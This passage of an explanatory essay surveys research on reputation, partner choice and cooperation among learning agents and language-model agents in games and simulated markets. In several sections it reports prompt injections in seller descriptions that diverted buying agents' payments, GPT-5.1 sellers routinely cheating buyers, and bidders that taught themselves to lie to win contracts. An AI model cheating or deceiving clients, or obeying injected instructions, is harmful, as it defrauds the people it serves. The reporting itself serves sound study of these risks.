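For about the first 2,500 episodes of training, agents had not learned whom to pick, and nearly all of them cheated. Then they learned to pick agents that had cooperated in their last game, but mostly to cheat them. From about episode 5,000, more agents began to cheat partners who had cheated last time and cooperate with the rest, which is tit for tat applied to a stranger's record. Exploiting others became harder, and from about episode 7,500 mutual cooperation rose steadily. Around episode 10,000 it became the most common outcome, and about 90% of chosen partners had cooperated in their last game. By episode 15,000 the population had mostly settled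 into cooperation.

Agents could choose their partners from the beginning, but this made no difference until they learned to use the records. At first, the records helped defectors find agents to exploit. Cooperation spread only after agents also learned to defect in return.

The payoffs may have helped. None was negative, so an agent could not lose points by being chosen, and agents that looked cooperative played more games. In the parcel game, a cheated trader loses a point, so being chosen often would have hurt the first cooperators. Subtracting the same amount from every payoff makes no difference when the number of games is fixed, but it can matter when players compete for games.

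A record of one move was also unfair to some agents. An agent that cheated in response to a cheat looked like a cheat in the next round, so fewer agents chose it. Agents that always cooperated avoided this penalty but still benefited when others punished cheats, and for a time they earned the most. If every agent had always cooperated, however, cheats could have exploited them easily again.

More random moves sped up the four phases but left agents cooperating less at the end. With too few, agents had not reached cooperation even after twice as many episodes.

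### Language models with partners they cannot refuse

A language model can play a game from a written description, without training on that game. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this ability to compare several ways of supporting cooperation among the same models. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasoned before answering and one that did not. The instructions told each model to maximize its own points and gave the moves neutral labels such as A0 and A1.

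The models played four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the public goods game, three players could each contribute one point, and the pot grew by half. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each named a price from 2 to 5 dollars. If the prices matched, both earned that amount. Otherwise the seller with the lower price earned that price plus 2 dollars, and the other earned it minus 2 dollars, so each had a reason to undercut. In the trust game, one player decided whether to invest more money with another, who decided at the same time whether to share the returns.

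Left to play each game once, the newer models nearly always cheated, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in every game except public goods. Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four arrangements:

- **Repetition:** the same players met again and again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation:** players changed partners every round but saw records of recent games. A simpler record covered a partner's own games, while a fuller one also covered the earlier games of the people he had played.
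- **Mediation:** players could hand their move to a third party that followed published rules.
- **Contracts:** players could agree in advance on payments that depended on their moves.

The table rescales average payoffs so that 0 is what players earn if everyone cheats and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
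|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Simpler reputation record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Fuller reputation record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game without contracts, these scores match the share of cooperative moves, with later rounds counting for less because the game might have ended by then. In the trust game, however, once the first player invests, the two earn 20 points between them whether or not the second player shares. A high score therefore means that first players invested, but their partners may have kept everything.

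In theory, all of these arrangements can support full cooperation. With a permanent threat of punishment, a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma needs only a 50% chance of another round to be better off cooperating. But universal cheating is also an equilibrium, and the models did not do much better than that when they had reputation records. In the traveler's dilemma, the records brought no improvement.

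This may be partly because the models didn't reward good records, which are worth protecting only if others reward them. The models cheated 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just cheated, as the theory requires, but they also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record yet.

Scores were lower with the fuller records in all four games, though only slightly in three of them. Fuller records should have helped, because they can show whether a player cheated an honest partner or was punishing a cheat, which Anastassacos's one-move records could not. Models may have trouble using long histories. In the prisoner's dilemma, cutting the fuller record from three rounds to two raised cooperation from 36% to 54%.

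Models with the simpler record cooperated less when the game was likely to last longer. Their cooperation rate was 54% with a 70% chance of another round, 41% with an 80% chance and 32% with a 90% chance. This result is harder to explain, because a selfish player who plans ahead should cooperate more when the game is likely to last longer. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination only three times, so small differences between these figures mean little.

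The reputation test in *CoopEval* measures the effect of information without partner choice, because the experimenters drew each player's partner at random and no player could refuse. A model that saw a bad record could protect itself only by cheating, which then went on its own record, and a good record could not attract more partners. In the trust games that Huck and colleagues ran with people, a little information worked best when people could also choose between partners. *CoopEval* can't show whether the same is true of language models.

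### How mediators and contracts work

In the parcel game, a mediator could send sound goods for both traders if both hand over their moves. If only one does, it would send rubbish for that trader. A trader who expects his partner to use the mediator then gets 2 points by using it too, and at most 0 by acting alone. If his partner stays out, the mediator cheats on his behalf, as he would have done anyway, so using it never leaves him worse off.

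If a mediator always sent sound goods, even for a client whose partner didn't use it, the partner could stay out and cheat the client. Nobody would then have a selfish reason to use the mediator.

A contract changes the payoffs instead. Suppose both traders agree that anyone who sends rubbish pays the other 3 points. With the parcel payoffs, the game becomes:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
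|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Honesty is now better whatever the partner does. Any payment above 2 points, the gain from cheating an honest partner, would have this effect.

The models had to design these rules themselves. Each player proposed a mediator or a contract, all of them voted on the proposals, and the one with the most approvals went into effect. A contract also needed every player's signature. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as cheating whatever the other player did, and in the public goods game 94% did. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. Contracts did better than mediators on average, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to hand over their moves to a mediator, even when doing so was in their interest.

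Contracts could also shift points from one player to another. With contracts, the version of Gemini that did not reason first averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too generous in these games. Claude's results varied widely between runs.

Mediators and contracts both require a power of enforcement that traders in an anonymous market lack. A mediator has to control its clients' moves, and somebody has to make traders pay what they owe under a contract. The judge in Milgrom, North and Weingast's model could do neither, so he relied on cheats wanting to trade again. The high scores for mediators and contracts are therefore evidence that language models can use enforcement when it is available. Those scores don't depend on anyone being able to find another partner.

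Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most, so that successful models gradually took over the population. With no arrangement, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. It rose from 0.59 to 0.99 with repetition and to almost exactly 1 with mediators or contracts, because models that cheated or misplayed lost users. This choice differs from Tullock's because users pick the agent that represents them, not the partners it deals with. The simulations left out the reputation games because the method didn't suit games in which partners kept changing.

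### Leaving an opponent early

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025), an agent could leave a repeated prisoner's dilemma after any round and move on to its next opponent. It had a limited number of rounds for the whole tournament, so each round with a cheat left one fewer to play with someone better. It had no records to help it find a good partner. It knew only what it had learned about an opponent in its own earlier games, and the program hid even the opponent's name in the first round.

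Tonini and Galke studied competition between groups. Six copies of the same model played as individuals, as two teams whose members played only the other team, or as two teams whose members also played their teammates. Each figure in the table is the share of cooperative moves, averaged over five tournaments.

| Model | Individuals | Teams, opponents only | Teams, everyone plays everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
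| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 agents cooperated most when they played both teammates and rivals, mainly because they cooperated with teammates. Cogito behaved differently, but it also did worst on questions about the rules and its opponents' behavior, so it may not have understood the game well.

Agents could leave their partners in every version, so that option does not explain the differences in the table. To measure its effect, the experimenters would have had to run the same tournament without it. The low cooperation rates for individuals still show that Qwen3 and Phi-4 can cheat most of the time even when their partners can leave.

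### Gossip about assigned partners

Like *CoopEval*, *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents information but no choice of partner, yet it found much more cooperation. Its agents played a donation game in which one could give up 1 point so that another received 5. Each agent alternated between donor and recipient, and no pair met twice. In one version, only the two agents involved knew what the donor had done. In the other, the recipient sent a public message about the donor's action, which could range from praise to harsh criticism. Nobody checked whether the message was true.

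Without messages, a selfish donor has no reason to give. With them, an agent who helps today can expect help in the next round. If it weights that round by δ, helping pays when

5δ ≥ 1, so δ ≥ 0.2.

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models. The first column of figures shows how often each model gave without gossip at a discount factor of 0.99, and the other columns show how often it gave with gossip at three discount factors.

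| Model | No gossip, δ = 0.99 | Gossip, δ = 0.99 | Gossip, δ = 0.5 | Gossip, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 97% | 1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 65% | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 36% | 4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 0% | 94% | 90% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 1% | 24% |
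| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 62% | 50% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning and o4-mini behaved roughly as the theory predicts, giving when a good reputation was worth having and stopping when future payoffs counted for too little. GPT-4o mini gave every time, even at a discount factor of 0.1, when helping was not in its interest. Its cooperation is therefore weak evidence about whether gossip deters selfish agents.

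Several differences from *CoopEval* could account for the better results. A gift was worth five times what the donor gave up, compared with twice in *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, and agents dealt with copies of the same model instead of a mixture of models. The donation game also makes caution less harmful. The recipient cannot cheat the donor, so an agent can safely help someone with a good record. Keeping the point from a known cheat is much like refusing to deal with him.

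When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or a 1, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told which number meant good conduct. Even when the agents had been told, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages.

Gossip was fairly robust to abuse. When one agent always kept its points and never sent messages, the others gave to it less often as reports accumulated. In another test, two agents always cheated, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than this pair, because they could compare what they heard with their own experience.

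### Choosing partners by reputation

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combined reputation with a network that agents could change. Twenty agents, all using GPT-4o mini, started with no links. Some had instructions to care about the group and others to look after themselves. After a game, an agent wrote a short description of its partner's conduct, gave it a score from −1 to 1, and decided whether to deal with that partner again. It could also pass on gossip. An agent that heard gossip about a former partner could cut the link, but gossip alone could not create a link between strangers.

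The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, a game about joining a voluntary energy-saving program, and a game in which a trustee could break a promise to an investor. The table gives the average rates of cooperation, joining and successful investment over the last five rounds of five runs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
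| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

With reputations, cooperative agents formed dense clusters and left the cheats with few links. Agents without reputations also had a network, but it did little to protect them because they kept no account of how others had behaved, and in the investment game it eventually collapsed. Similarly, Anastassacos's agents gained nothing from choosing partners before they learned to read the records.

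The table can't separate the effect of reputation from that of choice, because none of the four versions gave agents reputations while an outsider assigned their partners. The system also prompted each agent to write down how others probably saw it, which may have encouraged good behavior by itself. GPT-4o mini might respond especially strongly to such prompting, given how readily it gave in the donation game. Ren and colleagues also tested the system with three other models to check that it was robust.

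Their main experiments always used 20 agents, and Tonini and Galke always used six, so neither design can show whether having more potential partners would strengthen cooperation or make it easier for cheats to move on.

Gossip added only two to four percentage points once agents had reputations from their own dealings. One reason may be that the agents seldom warned one another. In the energy-saving game, about 90% of their gossip was positive, and the agents they talked about most tended to have the best reputations. An agent can use praise to decide which partners to keep, but not to learn which ones to avoid.

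## Marketplaces run by AI agents

A program that shops for its owner can write to hundreds of sellers in the time a person takes to phone one. If having many possible partners keeps traders honest, traders should be unusually honest in markets run by such programs. In simulations so far, however, buying agents have made little use of their wide choice of sellers.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market in which some agents buy for customers and others sell for businesses. In one version, 100 customers choose among 300 Mexican restaurants. A customer might want a plate of flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent searches a directory, asks restaurants about their menus and prices, waits for offers and pays for one. An order that meets all her requirements is worth twice the usual price of the food to her, and any other order is worth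 nothing. If the usual price is 12 dollars, an order that meets them all at 10 dollars leaves her 14 dollars better off, while the same meal without live music leaves her 10 dollars worse off.

When Bansal and colleagues gave each agent only the three businesses that suited its customer best, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents did worse with an ordinary keyword search, and worse still as the search returned more businesses. Going from 3 businesses to 100 cut customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models wrote to only a few of the businesses they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to all of them, but this didn't improve its purchases.

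With every model, agents also took the first offer they received most of the time (60% to 100%, depending on the model and the market) and seldom took the third. This does no harm when the offers are equally good, but an agent that writes to more businesses also writes to more unsuitable ones, and one of those may answer first. Bansal and colleagues think this may be why longer lists led to worse purchases.

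These were 2025 models, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so newer agents may compare offers more carefully. The agents didn't learn from past purchases, so a restaurant could not win customers by treating earlier ones well.

### Offers that nobody compares

A rival puts pressure on a seller only if some customers might choose the rival instead. Suppose a meal costs any restaurant 10 dollars to make and is worth 20 dollars to every customer. If all customers take the first offer they get, every restaurant can charge 20 dollars, because a lower price wouldn't attract more customers.

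Now suppose that a share q of customers get two offers and take the cheaper one. Kenneth Burdett and Kenneth Judd showed in 1983 that sellers in such a market charge a range of prices. A restaurant that charges the full 20 dollars sells only to customers who have a single offer, and in equilibrium it must earn as much as the cheaper restaurants do. This fixes the average price:

average price = 10 + 10(1 − q).

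The average price is 19 dollars if a tenth of customers compare offers, and 15 dollars if half do. The number of restaurants doesn't appear in the formula, so customers would pay the same with 3,000 restaurants as with 300.

Being able to choose partners encourages honesty only if agents use past experience to choose. A restaurant that serves bad food loses a customer only if her agent remembers and looks elsewhere next time. If agents take the first offer, a restaurant gains more from replying faster than from cooking better food.

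Comparing offers helps only if the agent can resist false claims. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, some businesses' descriptions contained invented awards, invented reviews or warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others contained prompt injections, which are text written to look like instructions the buying agent must obey. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although the more aggressive injections worked on Gemini in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, injections often sent all the payments to the dishonest business.

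### Sellers who know what the buyer needs

A driver whose car runs again after an expensive repair may never learn whether it needed that repair. Economists call such services credence goods, because the buyer has to trust the seller about what she needs. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated markets for credence goods, with GPT-5.1 playing four sellers and four buyers.

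Each buyer is equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and only the sellers can tell which. The small treatment costs a seller 2 points and cures only small problems, while the big treatment costs 6 and cures both. A cure is worth 10 points to the buyer, who has to pay whether or not the treatment works. Sellers post a price for each treatment. Each buyer then either picks a seller or stays out and earns 1.6 points.

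A seller can undertreat a big problem, overtreat a small one, or give the small treatment and charge for the big one. If nothing prevents it, a selfish seller does best by giving everyone the small treatment and charging for the big one. A buyer who expects this has an even chance of a cure, worth 5 points on average, so she should pay no more than 3.4.

In markets that lasted one round, sellers without a stated goal asked about 8 points on average for the big treatment and planned to cheat, and all the buyers stayed out. The same happened when sellers had instructions to maximize their own payoff. All the buyers entered when legal liability forced sellers to cure every problem. Sellers who had no instruction to care about buyers still overcharged, but this only moved points from buyers to sellers.

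In another version, buyers could see which treatment they had received, so sellers had to charge the matching price. Sellers told to maximize their own payoff asked for about 5 points for the small treatment and 9 for the large one. They would earn 3 points from either, so they had nothing to gain by giving the wrong one. Even so, no buyer accepted. Sellers without a stated goal asked for about 4 and 7 points, which made the small treatment more profitable for them, and every buyer accepted. A buyer who always gets the small treatment for 4 points can expect to gain 1 point, which is less than they would get by staying out.

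The buyers responded to how low the prices were and ignored the incentives those prices gave the seller. Cheating was common among both groups of sellers, so the buyers who stayed out probably lost little.

### Low prices and continued fraud

In markets that lasted 16 rounds, sellers cut their prices after the first few rounds and most buyers entered the market. In half of these markets, buyers could recognize each seller and remember how that seller had treated them, but they learned nothing about other buyers' experiences. The table compares the results with those of an earlier experiment on people by Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter.

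| Players | Could buyers recognize sellers? | Big problems undertreated | Average price paid | Buyers per active seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | 73% | 5.35 | 1.5 |
| People | Yes | 64% | 5.80 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | No | 99.8% | 4.66 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | Yes | 87% | 4.63 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | No | 100% | 3.95 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | Yes | 100% | 4.11 | 2.7 |

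The agents paid less than people did, and more of them chose the cheapest seller, but sellers undertreated them more often. The low prices help explain the undertreatment, since the big treatment costs the seller 6 points, and a seller who provides it for less than 5 loses more than a point. As in Klein and Leffler's theory, sellers have no reason to provide good service when buyers push the price below its cost.

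A buyer could still punish a seller by leaving after a failed treatment. The GPT-5.1 buyers rarely did this effectively, and they kept coming back when the price was low enough. Letting buyers recognize sellers made sellers without a stated goal somewhat more honest, but it didn't change how often payoff-maximizing sellers undertreated.

Erlei and Meub also report large effects on income. Buyers facing payoff-maximizing sellers earned a total of 160 points when they couldn't recognize sellers and only 55 when they could. This gap may have little to do with reputation. If half of all problems are big and sellers undertreat all the big ones, a market can earn at most 12 points a round on average, but the markets without recognition earned about 15. Small problems probably came up more than half the time in those markets, which would have raised buyers' incomes whether or not they could recognize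 sellers.

Changing the sellers' instructions made far more difference than reputation. When Erlei and Meub told sellers to care only about fairness, or only about the total payoff, sellers undertreated at most about 6% of big problems in the markets without verification or liability. But sellers who cared about the total payoff charged so little that they lost about a point a round, and a company would be unlikely to keep running an agent like that.

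### What competition selects for

Owners tend to copy agents that make money and shut down those that don't. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) simulated this with populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each question.

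Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, agents were fined 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but agents paid 1 unit for each token they wrote (roughly a short word or part of one). When an agent went bankrupt, another copy of Claude created a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the payment rules or how they were doing.

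To break even, an agent had to get at least 80% of its answers right in the first market and use at most 100 tokens in the second. The original agents got about 37% right and used about 310 tokens, so a typical agent would go bankrupt in about five rounds in either market.

| | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens, round 1 | Tokens, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
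| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy fell to 10% in the market that charged for tokens, even though that market didn't reward wrong answers. The model needs to write out its working to multiply large numbers, and the surviving prompts told it not to. One began, "You are a silent calculator". Accuracy also seemed to drift upward when the experimenters replaced agents at random, so rewriting the prompts may itself explain some of the rise to 94% in the other market, though the fall in the first market went in the opposite direction.

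Buyers who can't check answers and pick the cheapest agent create much the same pressure as paying in full for wrong answers, so that setup is less unrealistic than it may seem. Buyers who judge agents by their promises create a different pressure. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts in 50 made-up business situations. Each bidder had a private description of its true abilities, and GPT-4o, playing the client, saw only what the bidders said. After a session, a bidder could review what had happened and rewrite its own instructions.

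Without any instruction about deception, the six models won 2–10% of contracts before this revision and 20–48% after it. The share of their messages containing a false claim also rose, from 36–64% to 48–78%. Since the bidders already lied in most sessions at the start, much of their improvement may have come from learning to bid better in general.

Ying and colleagues also told some bidders to revise their instructions toward honesty. Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contract, but some models did worse in new situations than bidders that had revised toward deception. These results are a poor test of whether honesty can compete, because the auditor still counted more than five false claims a session from the supposedly honest Gemini and Kimi bidders.

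El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on messages that a simulated audience had preferred. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons, though often from a low level. The largest increase, 189%, was in the share of Qwen's social media posts that contained false information, which rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. With the same training method, the share for Llama fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

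In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's pitches 56% of the time. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training, but its sales barely rose, so competition can produce lies that don't increase sales.

In both experiments, the audience chose before anything was delivered, and nobody complained afterward. A bidder that exaggerated its abilities never had to do the work. Pilgrim's fines show that competition can favor accuracy when somebody checks the results and errors are expensive enough.

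### Many agents, few models

Hundreds of agents may run on a handful of models, so the number of agents can greatly overstate how many independent alternatives a buyer has. Suppose 100 repair agents are for hire, of which 70 run on one model, 20 on another and 10 on a third. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal-sized competitors that would produce the same concentration:

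1 / (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.9.

If agents running on the same model behave alike, the buyer effectively has fewer than two suppliers. Second opinions also lose their value. If ten independent agents each have a 20% chance of missing a fault, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million, but if the ten are copies that always make the same mistakes, it is still 20%.

Erlei and Meub's markets come close to this extreme. All four sellers ran on GPT-5.1 with the same instructions, so a buyer who was undertreated and switched sellers would usually be undertreated again. Competition can also reduce variety over time. In eight of Pilgrim's ten runs with token charges, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder.

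Still, agents on the same model can behave very differently. Pilgrim's most and least accurate populations both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one sentence in the instructions changed GPT-5.1 from a seller that habitually cheated to one that was mostly honest. A buyer needs to know how similarly the agents behave, and she can't work that out from their model names alone.

Near-copies can also be useful rivals. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies auctions in which agents bid for the right to answer a user's question and then receive a reward based on the quality of the answer. A strong agent may bid too low, hoping for a larger profit, and lose to a weaker one. In general, the auction is guaranteed to achieve only at least about 63% of the best possible value.

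Close substitutes raise this guarantee because they make low bids riskier. If at least two bidders can always provide half of the average best value, the guarantee rises to 82%. If several bidders instead reach 90% of that value at least nine times in ten, the guarantee is about 74% with four such bidders and about 84% with 16. Trivedi and colleagues point out that cheap models trained to imitate the best ones could provide this competition. But their auction requires someone to measure the quality of the answers, which the buyers of credence goods couldn't do.

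### Starting again under a new name

People can open new accounts to escape a bad record, and AI agents make this even easier. An owner can shut down an agent that has cheated its clients and run the same program under another name.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) analyzes when reputation can keep such an agent honest. In its model, a better and longer record brings in more business. This gives the agent more to lose, but clients also trust it with more money that it could steal.

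Suppose an agent handles 1,000 dollars of clients' money a month and keeps 200 as its fee. If it steals the money, it gains 800 dollars and earns nothing until its new identity has built up a record, which takes n months. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, honesty pays if

200(0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ) ≥ 800.

Rebuilding the record must therefore take at least six months. If the agent handles ten times as much money for ten times the fee, both sides of the condition grow tenfold and the minimum is still six months, so a larger business doesn't make the agent any more trustworthy in this example.

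A deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats can shorten the time needed. If the agent must deposit 500 dollars each month and gets the money back a month later, three months are enough. But tying up this money costs an honest agent the equivalent of 50 dollars a month, a quarter of its fee. Gatta and colleagues also find in their model that larger deposits discourage theft but make honest work more expensive.

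### Public registries of agents

By late 2026, developers had built several systems for recording who agents are and how they have behaved. One of the most closely studied is ERC-8004, a standard for registries on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. The stated purpose of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is to help agents from different organizations find and trust one another. The registries opened on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and on others soon afterward.

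- **Identity:** a number for each agent, its payment address, and a link to a file that lists its services.
- **Reputation:** ratings from clients, each with a number, optional labels and sometimes a link to evidence such as a payment.
- **Validation:** the results of independent checks on an agent's work.

No central authority runs the registries. Each owner controls their agent's entry and can sell it, so a good record can pass to someone who didn't earn it. According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer*, nobody can ban an agent, although clients can stop using it. Anyone except an agent's owner or authorized operator can rate it, even without having dealt with it, and owners can still rate their own agents by opening another account.

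In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 173,473 registrations and more than 150,000 ratings on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers who appeared to be coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
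| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues identified coordinated reviewers by checking whether the same source had first funded their accounts. This method might also catch unrelated people who used the same funding service, so the true shares could be lower. The finding about the lack of evidence behind the ratings doesn't depend on this method. Validation registries could not make up for the missing evidence, because Xiong and colleagues found none operating on the three blockchains.

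Faking a good score is cheap. On Base, an agent with ten ratings that average 80 could raise its average to 90 with ten more ratings of 100, for less than 3 cents in total. The registry doesn't limit ratings to 100, so a single rating of 190 would have the same effect. Agents also had little business to protect, since the median agent on Base had received about 70 cents in the payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace.

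Records don't always follow an agent from one blockchain to another either. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* describes its developer's experience of having one agent on three blockchains, with three separate identities and scores and nothing to show that they belong together. An agent can therefore cheat on one blockchain and keep its good reputation on another, much as a merchant could cheat at a small fair and return to Champagne in good standing.

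Several proposals would make fake ratings harder to produce. Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median instead of an average, limiting each reviewer's influence, and tying ratings to real payments. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends linking every agent to a verified person, which would show when a hundred endorsements all come from one owner's agents. This would also make it harder to abandon a bad record, but whoever verifies the owners could be careless or corrupt, as brokers can be.

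Escrow relies less on reputation. Under ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026, a client pays for a task in advance and an evaluator decides whether the money goes to the agent or back to the client. Language models did well with this kind of enforcement in *CoopEval*, but ERC-8183 works only if the evaluator is honest and can judge the work.

Another approach is to replace ratings with payment records. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used 66 million payments by agents, worth $6.1 million in total, to rate providers. A provider rates well for a particular buyer if its payments connect it to providers that buyer already trusts. Fake customers who only pay one another have no such connection, and creating one takes real spending. In simulated attacks on the ratings seen by 813 buyers, manipulation cost the equivalent of 20% of those buyers' total spending.

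Payments show that customers bought a service, but not that they got what they needed. The GPT-5.1 buyers in Erlei and Meub's markets kept paying sellers who gave them less service than they needed, so a rating based on payments could have made those sellers look trustworthy.

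## Where a choice of partners does not help: shared goods and cartels

When a buyer leaves a dishonest seller, the seller loses her business and no honest trader suffers. Villagers who share a dike can refuse to trade with a neighbor who won't help pay for it, but the dike still keeps his house dry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes Hume's argument that two neighbors can easily agree to drain a meadow they own together, because each sees that the project will fail without him. Hume thought a thousand people could hardly ever do the same, since each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the others.

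### Paying for a dike

Suppose the ten villagers who could each put 10 dollars into a common pot are paying for such a dike, and let their number vary. Each dollar paid still produces 3 dollars' worth of protection, which all n villagers share equally. If k of the others pay, a villager gains 30(k + 1)/n − 10 dollars by paying too, and 30k/n by holding back. Holding back is therefore better by

10 − 30/n dollars,

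however many others pay. Two villagers have no dilemma, because each gets back 15 dollars from her own 10. In any group of more than three, paying loses money.

If the villagers face the same choice every month, they could agree to stop paying forever once anyone holds back. Paying is then worthwhile if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (n − 3)/(3(n − 1)).

The last column of the table assumes that each villager forgets to pay one month in a hundred.

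| Villagers | Return on one's own 10 dollars | Gain from holding back | Lowest discount factor that works | Chance that someone forgets this month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $7.50 | $2.50 | 0.11 | 4% |
| 10 | $3.00 | $7.00 | 0.26 | 10% |
| 100 | $0.30 | $9.70 | 0.33 | 63% |
| 1,000 | $0.03 | $9.97 | 0.33 | over 99.9% |

In theory the threat works even for a thousand villagers, since the required discount factor never rises above one-third. But they would all have to give up the dike after one missed payment, and someone would almost certainly miss one in the first month.

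### Whether larger groups do worse

The economist Mancur Olson made group size central to the study of politics with *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). As Olson (2008) summarizes the argument in *Collective Action*, people who share an interest gain from its success whether or not they helped. A member of a group of ten equals gets a tenth of what her own effort achieves, but only a millionth in a group of a million. In a large group, one person's failure to help also has no noticeable effect on anyone else, so members have no reason to bargain with each other. Olson thought this explained why consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed rarely have strong organizations, while a few large firms often do.

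Large groups can still organize if they offer members something they can withhold from everyone else, which Olson called a selective incentive. American farm organizations, for example, collected dues by deducting them from the rebates that farmers received from cooperatives. A farmer could benefit from a higher crop price without joining, but he had to join to get professional services or cheap insurance. The organization thus ties the shared good to an ordinary exchange that it can refuse to nonmembers.

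The effect of group size depends on the kind of good. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, argue that larger groups act less often if the cost of the good rises with the number who share it. A lighthouse costs the same whether ten ships use it or a thousand. If one shipowner in 500 would gain enough to pay for it alone, a group of ten owners has a 2% chance of including such a person, and a group of a thousand has an 86% chance. If that owner pays, the others use the lighthouse for free, which Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small.

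Size can even help when members have to divide the benefit. In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, Esteban and Ray (2001) studied groups that compete for a prize, such as a government subsidy. Doubling a group's size halves each member's share, so each works less, but not much less if extra effort quickly becomes more burdensome. Suppose the twentieth hour of campaigning is four times as unpleasant as the tenth. If an hour of campaigning has the same effect as before, members who stand to gain half as much each work about 71% as long, and the doubled group puts in 41% more hours in total. Groups that campaign with their own time fit this description better than groups that can borrow more money.

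### Two to nine players

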